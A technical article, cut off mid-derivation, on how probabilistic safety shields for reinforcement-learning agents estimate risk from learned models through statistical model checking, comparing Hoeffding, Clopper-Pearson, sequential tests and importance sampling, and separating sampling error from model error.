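# Statistical model checking as an additional source of uncertainty in learned safety shields

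## Shields, learned models and the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A safety shield checks each action an AI agent proposes and replaces it if the risk of a later failure is too high. Shields are used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. Such an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of those actions will be harmful. To block harmful actions before the agent takes them, a shield needs a model of the environment, which gives the probabilities of what happens next for each situation and action.

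In most applications nobody can write that model down in advance, so the shield relies on a learned model, an estimate of these probabilities from observed transitions. If the learned model is small, a computer can calculate the risk of an action exactly. If it is large, the shield estimates the risk by simulating possible futures in the model and counting how many end in failure. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking when the estimate has a stated tolerance (the largest error it allows for) and a stated error probability (the chance of a larger error). A count over a limited number of simulated futures is itself uncertain, so simulation adds an error that running more simulations can reduce, without reducing the error already in the learned model.

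### From absolute to probabilistic shields

Bloem and others first proposed shields for reactive systems, which are controllers that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. It describes a shield that comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, and one that comes after the agent and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. Later authors call these pre-shields and post-shields.

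Alshiekh and colleagues compute the original shields without probabilities, from a formal safety rule and a coarse, deliberately cautious abstraction of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent in a game, and the shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the opponent does. The shield must therefore look ahead. For example, it must make a car heading for a cliff brake while the car can still stop. The guarantee is absolute as long as the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. But the shield treats an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster the same as one that makes disaster certain, so in a noisy environment it may have to forbid nearly everything.

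*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the requirement. Its shield computes how likely a violation is after each available action and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one. With the paper's parameter set to 0.5, an action passes if its risk is at most twice the smallest risk available in that state. This relative rule has the advantage of always leaving the agent something to do, but it also allows an action with a risk of 0.8 when the best alternative has a risk of 0.4. Other shields therefore compare the risk with a fixed risk limit Δ, the highest risk at which the shield may let an action pass.

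### States, actions and policies

Almost all of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. This probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. The process also includes rewards for learning, but they aren't needed to calculate risk.

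*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the definition with a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. Because of the wind, a drone that flies north from one particular cell may arrive in the cell above or drift sideways into a building. The transition function gives the probability of each outcome.

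A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and averaging over the policy's actions gives a single set of transition probabilities:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

States and the transition probabilities between them form a Markov chain. A path is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, and the risk is the total probability of the paths that reach an unsafe state.

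Some states count as unsafe, such as a collision. Many safety rules concern the order of events, but these can also be expressed as rules against reaching unsafe states. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a shielding method for learned and known environments, uses a rule for the Atari game Seaquest that the player's submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states tracks how much of this time has passed. In a finite model, the automaton's state can be combined with the environment's state, so that breaking the rule means reaching a combined state labelled "unsafe". This construction increases the number of states.

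### Computing the risk step by step

The reachability probability is the probability that a path reaches a given set of states, here the unsafe ones, within n steps. Exact model checking computes it numerically from the transition probabilities. Write R_k(s) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps when starting from s. The standard definition, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, give it, has two parts:

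R_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0

R_{k+1}(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise Σ_{s′} P_π(s′ | s) · R_k(s′)

With no steps left, a path has failed only if it is already in an unsafe state. With k + 1 steps left, the risk is the average of the k-step risks at the possible next states, weighted by the chain's probability of moving to each. Starting from R_0 and applying the second line n times gives R_n.

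Take the smallest case that shows anything: a chain with one safe state and one failed state. The failed state is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it. Suppose that the learned model gives a chance of 0.001 per step of moving from safe to failed. Then R_0(safe) is 0 and R_1(safe) is 0.001. For two steps the rule gives 0.001 · 1 + 0.999 · 0.001 = 0.001999, slightly less than double, because a path can fail only once. A path avoids failure for n steps with probability 0.999^n, so in general

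R_n(safe) = 1 − 0.999^n

and for n = 30 this is 0.0296, or about 0.030.

The horizon n matters as much as the failure rate. Without a horizon, the risk in this chain is 1, since a failure that can happen at every step happens eventually, and a shield that looked infinitely far ahead would reject everything. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. If the horizon is too short, an agent may pass every check and still drift into a position from which every action is dangerous, a limitation that Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) acknowledge for their own shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by assuming that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every action whose eventual risk is too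 high. This is reasonable for a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance, since the crash follows within a bounded time. The two-state chain also satisfies the assumption, because its risk passes any limit below 1 once the horizon is long enough, but a shield with that horizon would reject every action.

### What the shield does with the number

A shield has to judge a particular action a, so it takes the first step with that action and lets some policy continue from there:

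R_n(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · R_{n−1}(s′)

This assumes that s is not already unsafe. The designer chooses which policy continues after the action, and that choice changes what the probability means. Jansen and colleagues use the safest behaviour in the model, so the result is the lowest risk still attainable after the action. In *RECREG*, the backup policy, which acts when the shield rejects a proposed action, takes over after the first step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent's ordinary policy, trained for reward, continue through the simulated future. A shield of this last kind reacts when the agent is heading for an unsafe state, even if there is still plenty of time to avoid it. If the backup policy continues, the shield can wait until a safe recovery is about to become too uncertain.

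If the risk is at most Δ, the shield passes the action to the environment unchanged. If it is higher, the shield discards the action and the backup policy chooses another. In the two-state example, the 30-step risk is 0.030, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 passes the action. It would reject the action if the learned failure chance rose above roughly 0.0017 per step, or if the failure chance stayed at 0.001 and the horizon grew to 52 steps.

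Rejecting an action does not guarantee safety, because the backup policy's own risk may also exceed Δ if the agent is already in a bad position. The backup policy may be a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or landing, or, as in both of Goodall and Belardinelli's methods, a second policy trained to avoid violations. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address the case where no action meets the limit by having the shield permit the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe.

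Notation varies between papers. *RECREG* and the *Communications* overview use ε for the risk limit, whereas ε below always means the tolerance of an estimate. Several papers also report the probability of staying safe, which is one minus the risk, so a safety probability of at least 0.95 is the same requirement as a risk of at most 0.05.

### Why the model is learned, and why large models are simulated

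Exact model checking requires a known P. In reinforcement learning P is usually unknown, so Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent explores. Collecting plenty of data and fitting a model before building the shield would leave the agent unprotected during data collection, when it has learned the least.

For a manageable number of states the estimate is a matter of counting. If D contains all transitions recorded so far, the natural estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is

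P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of times a in s led to s′) / (number of times the agent took a in s)

The 0.001 in the running example would come from one recorded failure per thousand steps taken in the safe state. Probabilistic shields have used learned components before. Jansen and colleagues estimated the behaviour of the other agents in their Pac-Man and warehouse environments from counts of observed moves, and they pointed out that the validity of the computed probabilities then depends only on the quality of the model.

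The model's size is a separate obstacle, because the recursion needs one value for every state and the number of states multiplies with every feature that the model includes. In an example from Li and colleagues, N professors have to answer a scheduling poll, and each of them is away, busy answering, or done. The joint model has 3^N states, which is 531,441 for twelve professors and about 3.5 billion for twenty. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021) notes that storing the vector of values and the transition matrix explicitly takes memory at least proportional to the number of states. Compressed representations help on models with enough regularity. Li and colleagues' tool runs the computation on graphics processors and is much faster than competing tools on selected problems, but they say that the exponential growth remains.

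Exact checking can still work for large problems if the model is made smaller. Jansen and colleagues removed everything irrelevant to safety from their models, which made them at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. Könighofer and colleagues build a model at run time that contains only the states the agent could reach in the near future. Neither method helps much when the agent sees only the pixels of a video game and there is no list of states to prune.

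In such settings the learned model is usually a world model, a neural network that predicts future states, often in a compressed representation. Given a state and an action, the network produces a distribution over next states. A program can draw a state from this distribution and repeat the process to generate a path. The network also predicts whether each state is unsafe. Drawing one path takes little computation, but summing over all possible paths is infeasible. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli sampled paths from the world model, arguing that exact checking requires too much computation for high-dimensional problems. Sampling does not require a table of all states, and the computation it needs depends on the number and length of the paths.

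### Three risks and two gaps

A shield that simulates a learned model involves three different probabilities of failure, all for the same state, action, subsequent policy and n.

The true risk p is the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the real environment. The shield's designers care about this risk, but the shield has no access to it. The model risk p̂ is the corresponding probability in the learned model. It has a definite value even when the model is too large for anyone to compute it. The sampled risk p̃ is the fraction of simulated paths that reach an unsafe state. A simulating shield compares only this fraction with Δ.

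The distance between what the shield uses and what matters splits into two parts:

p̃ − p = (p̃ − p̂) + (p̂ − p)

The first bracket is the sampling error, which varies between batches of simulated paths and tends to shrink as the batch grows. The second is the model error, which stays the same however many paths are simulated, because all the paths come from the same learned model. Either error can be positive or negative. If the sampled risk is too high, the shield intervenes unnecessarily and the agent loses some reward. If it is too low, the shield may allow a dangerous action.

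In the running example p̂ is 0.0296, and exact model checking would always allow the action. If a shield simulates 100 paths of 30 steps, about three will fail on average, but about one batch in thirteen will contain six or more failures. The shield will then compute a p̃ of at least 0.06 and reject the action. Simulating a million paths would almost rule out such a rejection by bringing p̃ very close to 0.0296, but p could still be above the limit if the environment fails more often than the recorded transitions suggest.

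## How simulated paths yield an estimate with a stated error

The task is to estimate the model risk p̂ from simulated paths, given a learned model, a state, an action and the policy followed afterwards. Whether the model resembles the real environment is a separate question.

### Each path as a yes-or-no trial

A simulated path starts with action a in state s, continues under the policy, and ends when it reaches an unsafe state or n steps have passed. The program records a 1 if the path failed and a 0 if it did not. Every path starts again from s with fresh random draws, so the m records X_1, …, X_m are independent, and each is 1 with probability p̂. They behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p̂, and the sampled risk is the share of heads:

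p̃ = (X_1 + X_2 + … + X_m) / m

The program has to store only the current state, even in a very large model. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) simulated a Markov chain with 17 billion states, using batches of 100 and 1,000 paths.

The method requires a fixed policy. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that simulation cannot handle a model that mixes random transitions with open choices, because the distribution to draw from is unspecified. A shield that lets the agent's policy or the backup policy continue meets the fixed-policy requirement. Jansen and colleagues' shield uses the lowest risk attainable under any policy, and counting failures under one policy does not give that risk.

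### How many paths are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For yes-or-no trials, the case that Okamoto had proved a few years before Hoeffding's general result, it reads

P(p̃ − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive t, p̃ exceeds p̂ by at least ε exactly when e^(t·Σ(X_i − p̂)) is at least e^(tmε). A positive random quantity reaches a level L with probability at most its mean divided by L. Since the trials are independent, the mean of e^(t·Σ(X_i − p̂)) is a product of m equal factors, each at most e^(t²/8). The probability that p̃ exceeds p̂ by at least ε is therefore at most e^(mt²/8 − tmε). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²).

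The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. By the union bound, the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²). To keep it at or below the error probability δ, we need

2e^(−2mε²) ≤ δ, which means m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Ngo and Legay (2016), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, use the same formula to check models of computer hardware. Some values:

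| Tolerance ε | Error probability δ | Paths m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 2.65 million |

A tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many paths. Reducing the error probability adds far fewer paths, because it appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 0.05 to 0.01 adds about 44% to the number of paths. This number does not depend on the number of states or the horizon, although a longer horizon makes each path slower to simulate.

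In the running example, p̂ is 0.0296 and the risk limit Δ is 0.05. With 738 paths, about 22 fail. If exactly 22 do, p̃ is 0.030, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the model risk could be anywhere between 0 and 0.08. That range includes Δ, so the shield cannot determine whether the action is acceptable. A tolerance of 0.02 would usually be enough to determine this, but it requires 4,612 paths.

### What the error probability means

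The error probability δ describes the estimation procedure. If a shield repeated the same check a thousand times, each time with a new batch of 738 paths, on average at most 50 of the estimates would be off by 0.05 or more. The range computed from any one batch, such as 0 to 0.08, either contains p̂ or doesn't. The 95% is the share of batches whose range would contain it.

Lowering δ makes the estimate more dependable but does not change the agent's chance of failing. With a model risk of 0.0296, about three in a hundred simulated futures end in failure, whether δ is 0.05 or one in a billion. δ and the risk limit Δ are both 0.05 in this example only by coincidence. δ applies to a single check, so a run with thousands of checks has thousands of opportunities for a miss.

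### Using the number of failures

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible p̂, including 1/2, where the outcomes of yes-or-no trials vary most. A shield mostly deals with risks near zero, where the outcomes vary far less. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes advantage of this by using the observed number of failures, K. Its upper end is the value of p̂ at which the probability of K or fewer failures is δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of K or more failures is δ/2. For the batch with 22 failures in 738 paths, the 95% interval runs from about 0.019 to 0.045. The whole interval is below the limit of 0.05, so the shield can allow the action, whereas Hoeffding's inequality left the decision open for the same paths.

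The difference is largest when no path fails. If the model risk were u, then m paths would all stay safe with probability (1 − u)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives a one-sided upper bound:

u = 1 − δ^(1/m)

With no failures in 512 paths and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0058. The one-sided Hoeffding bound for the same batch is 0.054, nine times as high and above the limit.

Control engineers also use the failure-free case as a test. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for constructing control policies, has a verification step that searches for counterexamples by sampling. If it finds none, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. By the formula above, 59 failure-free paths are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, 4,603 are enough, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.65 million. But the test is useful only for actions that almost never fail in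 the model. In the running example, 59 paths would include at least one failure about 83% of the time, even though the action is within the limit.

Even in the worst case, Clopper-Pearson needs fewer paths than the Hoeffding bound. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, proved that its interval is widest when half the trials succeed, so a program can find a sufficient m in advance by assuming that case. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, report 9,701 paths for Clopper-Pearson and 18,445 for Hoeffding. For estimating probabilities, they recommend Clopper-Pearson and advise against the Hoeffding bound.

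The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For many values of p̂ the probability is higher, so the interval is somewhat wider than necessary, and the name "exact", which statisticians often give it, is slightly misleading. Other methods give shorter intervals with the same guarantee, but Budde and colleagues describe them as intricate to program and very slow to compute.

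### Why the textbook interval can fail

The interval in most introductory textbooks relies on the normal approximation: for large m, the distribution of p̃ is close to a bell curve. Its 95% version, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̃ ± 1.96 · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/m)

If no path fails, p̃ is zero and so is the square root. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out, even though a model with a positive risk can easily produce a batch without failures. For samples of 20, the same paper gives an average coverage (the probability that the interval contains the true value) of 85.1% instead of 95%.

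The running example shows how this misleads a shield. Suppose the shield simulates 100 paths with p̂ = 0.0296. About 5% of such batches contain no failures, and the interval is the single point 0. Another 15% contain one failure, and the interval ends at 0.0295, just below the true value. Together with the rare batches that contain nine or more failures, these make the interval miss p̂ about 20% of the time, nearly always by being too low. A low failure count both lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, so the estimate looks most precise when the batch contains too few failures.

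Better approximations exist. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval, whose spread is calculated from each candidate value of p̂ instead of from p̃. Its coverage is close to 95% on average across all values of p̂. Average coverage is reasonable for a survey, but a safety check needs the stated confidence at the actual p̂, which is usually close to zero. Budde and colleagues therefore call a method sound only if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every p̂, and the plain Wilson interval does not meet this requirement.

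Meggendorfer and colleagues listed a corrected version of the Wilson interval among the methods with guaranteed coverage. But Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, later called it unsound because its coverage can fall slightly short when the confidence level is high and the probability is near 0 or 1. In their experiments, they used a version of their own simulator, MODES, that applied this interval to probabilities by default. A later version switched to Clopper-Pearson.

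### What the survey of tools found

Budde and colleagues also examined the default methods of statistical model checkers. Of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a given number of paths, five used a sound method, and three of those five used the inefficient Hoeffding bound. Of the ten tools that could choose the number of paths needed to reach a given tolerance, only two did so soundly, both with the Hoeffding bound. Two others used a method by Chen that appears sound in calculations but has no complete proof.

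Tests of MODES on 44 combinations of model, parameters and property examined whether unsound methods cause errors in practice. The tests estimated expected rewards, such as the average number of messages a protocol sends, not failure probabilities. For each combination, MODES computed 5,000 intervals at a stated confidence of 95%, each from 1,000 paths. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contained the reference value. The normal interval's coverage was below 95% in 31 of the 44 cases, and the shortfall was statistically significant in ten of them. Its lowest coverage was 90.8%.

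A procedure that adds paths until the normal interval is narrow enough did worse. Its coverage fell significantly short in 16 cases and was 72.3% in the worst case. Coverage never fell short with Hoeffding's inequality, but runs that used it to reach a given tolerance exceeded the ten-minute time limit 39 times.

A typical shortfall of a few percentage points may matter little in a performance study, but a shield is meant to detect rare outcomes, and the models in these tests were not chosen for them. Budde and colleagues built a small chain in which a rare but very large reward determines the average. With 500 paths, the normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

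### Stopping early

The intervals above assume that the shield fixes m before it starts. If it instead simulates a few paths, computes an interval, and adds more paths only when the result is unclear, the guarantee no longer holds, even for Clopper-Pearson. Each interval has a small chance of missing p̂, and a procedure that stops at the first clear result has many chances to stop at an interval that misses. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They found the mistake in most earlier work that estimates transition probabilities in rounds, where it invalidates the published correctness proofs.

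One valid alternative is to use part of δ for a rough first estimate and the rest to calculate how many further paths are enough for any value in that first interval. Another is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each path such that all the intervals simultaneously contain p̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. The shield can then stop sampling after any path. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews many other rules of this type.

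A shield may not need an estimate at all, since it only has to decide whether p̂ is above or below Δ. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, answers this directly. The designer chooses a risk p₀ that is clearly acceptable and a higher risk p₁ that is clearly not. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes the test as a running total that starts at zero. In the setting of a shield, it works as follows:

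- a failing path adds ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive;
- a safe path adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative;
- the shield rejects the action if the total reaches ln((1 − δ)/δ), and passes it if the total falls to minus that value.

Here δ is the intended probability of each kind of mistake, rejecting an acceptable action or passing an unacceptable one.

With p₀ = 0.04, p₁ = 0.06 and δ = 0.05, the boundaries are about 2.94 and −2.94. Each failure adds 0.405 and each safe path subtracts 0.021, so one failure cancels about 19 safe paths. The shield passes the action after 140 paths if none fail and rejects it after eight if all fail. With p̂ = 0.0296, the test takes about 350 paths on average, whereas a fixed-size sample based on Hoeffding's inequality would need nearly 15,000 to separate the same two risks.

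The closer p̂ is to the limit, the longer the test takes. When p̂ is exactly 0.05, the test needs about 1,000 paths on average. The gap between p₀ and p₁ is necessary because, as *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains, no test can keep both kinds of mistake rare if the true probability may lie exactly on the threshold. Inside the gap, either answer counts as correct, so an action with a model risk of 0.055 may pass despite the nominal limit of 0.05. A designer who wants the limit to hold strictly should set p₁ equal to Δ. With p₀ = 0.03 and p₁ = 0.05, the running example takes about 520 paths.

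Wald's boundaries are also approximate. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes, the designer aims for error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, but the theory guarantees only 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the actual error rates were about 0.175 and 0.082, lower than intended. With both targets at 0.05, the guaranteed value is 0.053, a minor difference. For a shield, the more serious drawback is probably that nobody can predict how long a particular test will take, and the agent has to wait for the result before acting.

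### Very rare failures

A tolerance of 0.01 says little about a risk of one in a million, because an estimate of zero already meets it. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that the margin of error should be set in proportion to the probability itself. This makes simulation expensive. The standard deviation of p̃, relative to p̂, is

√((1 − p̂)/(m·p̂))

To bring the relative standard error down to 10%, a program needs about 3,300 paths when p̂ is 0.0296, but about 100 million when p̂ is one in a million. Exact model checking does not have this problem, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out, but it needs a model small enough to analyse.

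The difficulty does not matter for many shields. If Δ is 0.05, an action is acceptable whether its risk is one in a million or one in a thousand, and a few hundred paths without a failure are enough to pass it. The number of paths needed becomes a problem when the limit itself is tiny. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million paths without a failure, for each action the shield checks.

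Importance sampling reduces the amount of simulation needed by simulating a changed model in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. It weights each failing path by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one, and counts each safe path as zero. The average over all simulated paths has expected value p̂, provided that every failing path that is possible in the original model is also possible in the changed one.

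Suppose the two-state chain fails with probability one in a million per step, so its 30-step risk is about 0.00003. Ordinary simulation needs about 3.3 million paths for a relative standard deviation of 10%. If the program raises the failure probability to 0.05 per step, about 79% of the paths fail, with weights between 0.00002 and 0.00009. Because these weights are similar, 55 paths give the same precision.

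This example is unusually easy because it has only one way to fail and it is obvious which probability to raise. In the ideal changed model, every path would fail and carry the same weight, so a single path would give the answer, but constructing that model requires already knowing p̂. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) presents a method of searching for a good approximation to the ideal model.

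If the changed model makes some route to failure less likely than it is in the original model, paths along that route are seldom drawn but carry very large weights. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that the estimate can be much worse than one from ordinary simulation. Hoeffding's inequality with the range 0 to 1 also no longer applies, because weights can exceed 1. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) says that the error is difficult to bound formally unless the changed model is known to be ideal. A shield that uses importance sampling may therefore get a precise estimate but lose the stated error probability, which was the reason for using statistical model checking.

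Importance splitting leaves the model unchanged. The programmer defines levels that lead towards failure, such as decreasing distances to an obstacle, and the program starts new paths from the states where earlier paths reached each level. If one path in ten gets from each level to the next, and failure is the fifth level, the risk is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the program only has to estimate five probabilities of about 0.1. The efficiency depends heavily on the choice of levels, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026).

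### Properties without a time limit

With a horizon of n steps, the program can classify every path as safe or unsafe after at most n steps. If the rule is that the agent must never reach an unsafe state, there is no such limit, and a path that has stayed safe for 10,000 steps may fail on the next one. If the program cuts paths off and counts those that have not yet failed as safe, it estimates only the risk up to the cut-off, which may be far below the risk over unlimited time.

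Simulating more paths is not enough to estimate a probability over unlimited time without extra information. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can rule out a very small chance of heads. It is enough to know which transitions are possible, or to have a lower bound p_min on the probability of every transition that can occur.

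*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses such a bound to end paths early. The program checks whether a path appears to have entered a set of states that it can never leave. If that set contains no unsafe state, the path will stay safe. If a state had an exit, the path would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit, so the chance of k visits without an exit is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.001, the program needs 4,603 visits to bring this chance down to 1%. In the two-state chain, 30 safe steps are almost no evidence that a path will stay safe, since a path that will eventually fail survives that long 97% of the time.

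Budde and colleagues point out that this test requires the program to store the states it has visited, possibly all the states in the model, and uses up part of the permitted error probability. Many tools avoid the test by assuming that a path that can no longer fail ends in a single state it never leaves. In a world model with continuous states, a path may never return to exactly the same state, and transition probabilities have no obvious lower bound. Neither approach suits such a model, so a shield that simulates one needs a finite horizon.

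## The error already present in the learned model

An interval computed from simulated paths estimates the model risk p̂. The true risk p can lie far outside that interval because the transition probabilities in the learned model are estimated from a limited number of real steps.

### Estimates from visit counts

For a small model, P̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of recorded visits to the state-action pair (s, a) that led to s′. If each visit is an independent draw from the same distribution, this share behaves like the share of failing paths in a simulated batch. If the true probability is q and there are N visits, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/N).

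Suppose that the true failure chance in the running example is 0.003 per step, three times the learned value. The true 30-step risk is then 1 − 0.997^30 = 0.086, and a shield with a risk limit of 0.05 should reject the action. Among 1,000 visits to the safe state the expected number of failures is three, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a record with only one failure is nothing unusual. The model risk depends entirely on this number:

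| Failures in 1,000 visits | Probability | Model risk p̂ over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.030 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.058 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.086 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.113 |
| 5 or more | 18% | 0.140 or more |

Even with exact model checking, the shield allows the action if the agent has recorded at most one failure, which happens about 20% of the time.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

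With one failure in the record, p̂ is 0.030. If the shield simulates 1,000 paths and 30 fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.020 to 0.043. If it simulates 100,000 paths and about 2,957 fail, the interval runs from 0.0285 to 0.0306. Both intervals contain p̂ but exclude the true risk of 0.086.

More simulation even makes the shield's decision slightly worse here. The right decision is now to reject the action, and a batch of 100 paths occasionally contains enough failures for the shield to do so, but a batch of 100,000 almost never does.

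If the agent has recorded no failures, the learned model gives failure a probability of zero, so every simulated path is safe. After 100,000 paths, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p̂ is 0.00003.

The same interval method gives a very different result for the real visits. One failure in 1,000 visits is compatible with a failure chance between 0.00003 and 0.0056 per step, which gives a 30-step risk between 0.0008 and 0.154. That range includes both the true risk and the limit, so these data are not enough to determine whether the action is acceptable.

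### Input uncertainty in stochastic simulation

Engineers who simulate factories, hospitals and call centres have the same problem, because they fit distributions of arrival or repair times to data and then run simulations with the fitted distributions. *Advanced Tutorial* (Song, Nelson and Pegden, 2014) defines input uncertainty as the variance in the simulation's expected output that comes from estimating these distributions. *Input Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation* (Barton, Lam and Song, 2022) uses the term Monte Carlo error for the remaining error, which comes from the limited number of simulation runs.

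Barton (2012), in *Tutorial*, describes a queue that holds up to 20 customers. Customers arrive every 1.25 minutes on average, service takes one minute on average, and the true mean number of customers in the system is about 3.8. An analyst knows the types of distribution that the times between arrivals and the service times follow, but estimates their means from 500 observations each. Barton repeated this 1,000 times, assuming each time that the simulation ran long enough to leave practically no error of its own. The result still had a more than 25% chance of being wrong by more than 25%.

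Song and colleagues split the variance of a simulation estimate into two terms. For a shield, their formula becomes

Var(p̃) = Var(p̂) + E[p̂(1 − p̂)] / m

The variance and the expected value on the right are taken over all the data sets the agent might have collected. Only the second term contains the number of paths m. In the running example, with 1,000 visits and a true failure chance of 0.003, the first term corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.047. With 1,000 paths, the second term corresponds to 0.009 and the sum of the two terms to 0.048. With 100,000 paths, the total falls to 0.047. The two terms are equal at about 35 paths, so in this example a shield gains little from simulating more than a few hundred.

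An analyst who can separate the terms knows whether to buy computing time or collect data. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) derives a measure for this purpose, the share of the overall uncertainty that comes from the inputs. But Var(p̂) describes variation across data sets that the analyst doesn't have. A common substitute is the bootstrap, which draws new data sets of the same size from the recorded one, with replacement, and refits the model to each. With one failure among 1,000 visits, most of these data sets contain between zero and three failures, and the middle 95% of the resulting model risks run from 0 to 0.086. This wide range rightly signals large uncertainty, but if the record contains no failure, neither does any data set drawn from it, and the bootstrap estimates the input uncertainty as zero. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting from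 a prior distribution over the failure chance, though with so few failures the choice of prior strongly affects the answer.

An interval also has to account for uncertainty in every estimated part of a simulation. In an experiment with 100 repetitions, *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) found that intervals had 82% coverage when they accounted only for uncertainty in the input distributions. Coverage was higher when the intervals also accounted for uncertainty in the simulation's other estimated parts.

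Song and colleagues add that even if the estimated inputs are right on average, the output may not be, because it is usually a nonlinear function of the inputs. They say the literature rarely notes this effect. The bias is small in the two-state chain, where the average model risk over all possible data sets is about 0.085 and the true risk is 0.086.

### From an error per step to an error over n steps

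The two-state chain has only one unknown probability. In a larger model, each state-action pair has its own estimated distribution with its own small error, and a guarantee requires a bound on how far all these errors together can shift the n-step risk.

The usual measure of the error in one transition is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

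TV(P, P̂) = ½ · Σ_{s′} |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|

Suppose a drone flying north reaches the next cell with probability 0.80, drifts east with probability 0.15 and hits a building with probability 0.05, and the learned model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. The differences are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, which sum to 0.10. This sum is the L1 distance, and multiplying it by the factor ½ gives the distance used here, 0.05. In the two-state chain, the distance between failure chances of 0.003 and 0.001 is 0.002.

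Now suppose that this distance is at most α in every state, for the policy under consideration. The n-step risks in the environment and in the model then differ by at most nα. This is a version of a result by Kearns and Singh known as the simulation lemma, and it follows from the recursion for R_k. Let R̂_k be the k-step risk in the learned model, and let d_k be the largest difference between R_k and R̂_k in any state. For a safe state s,

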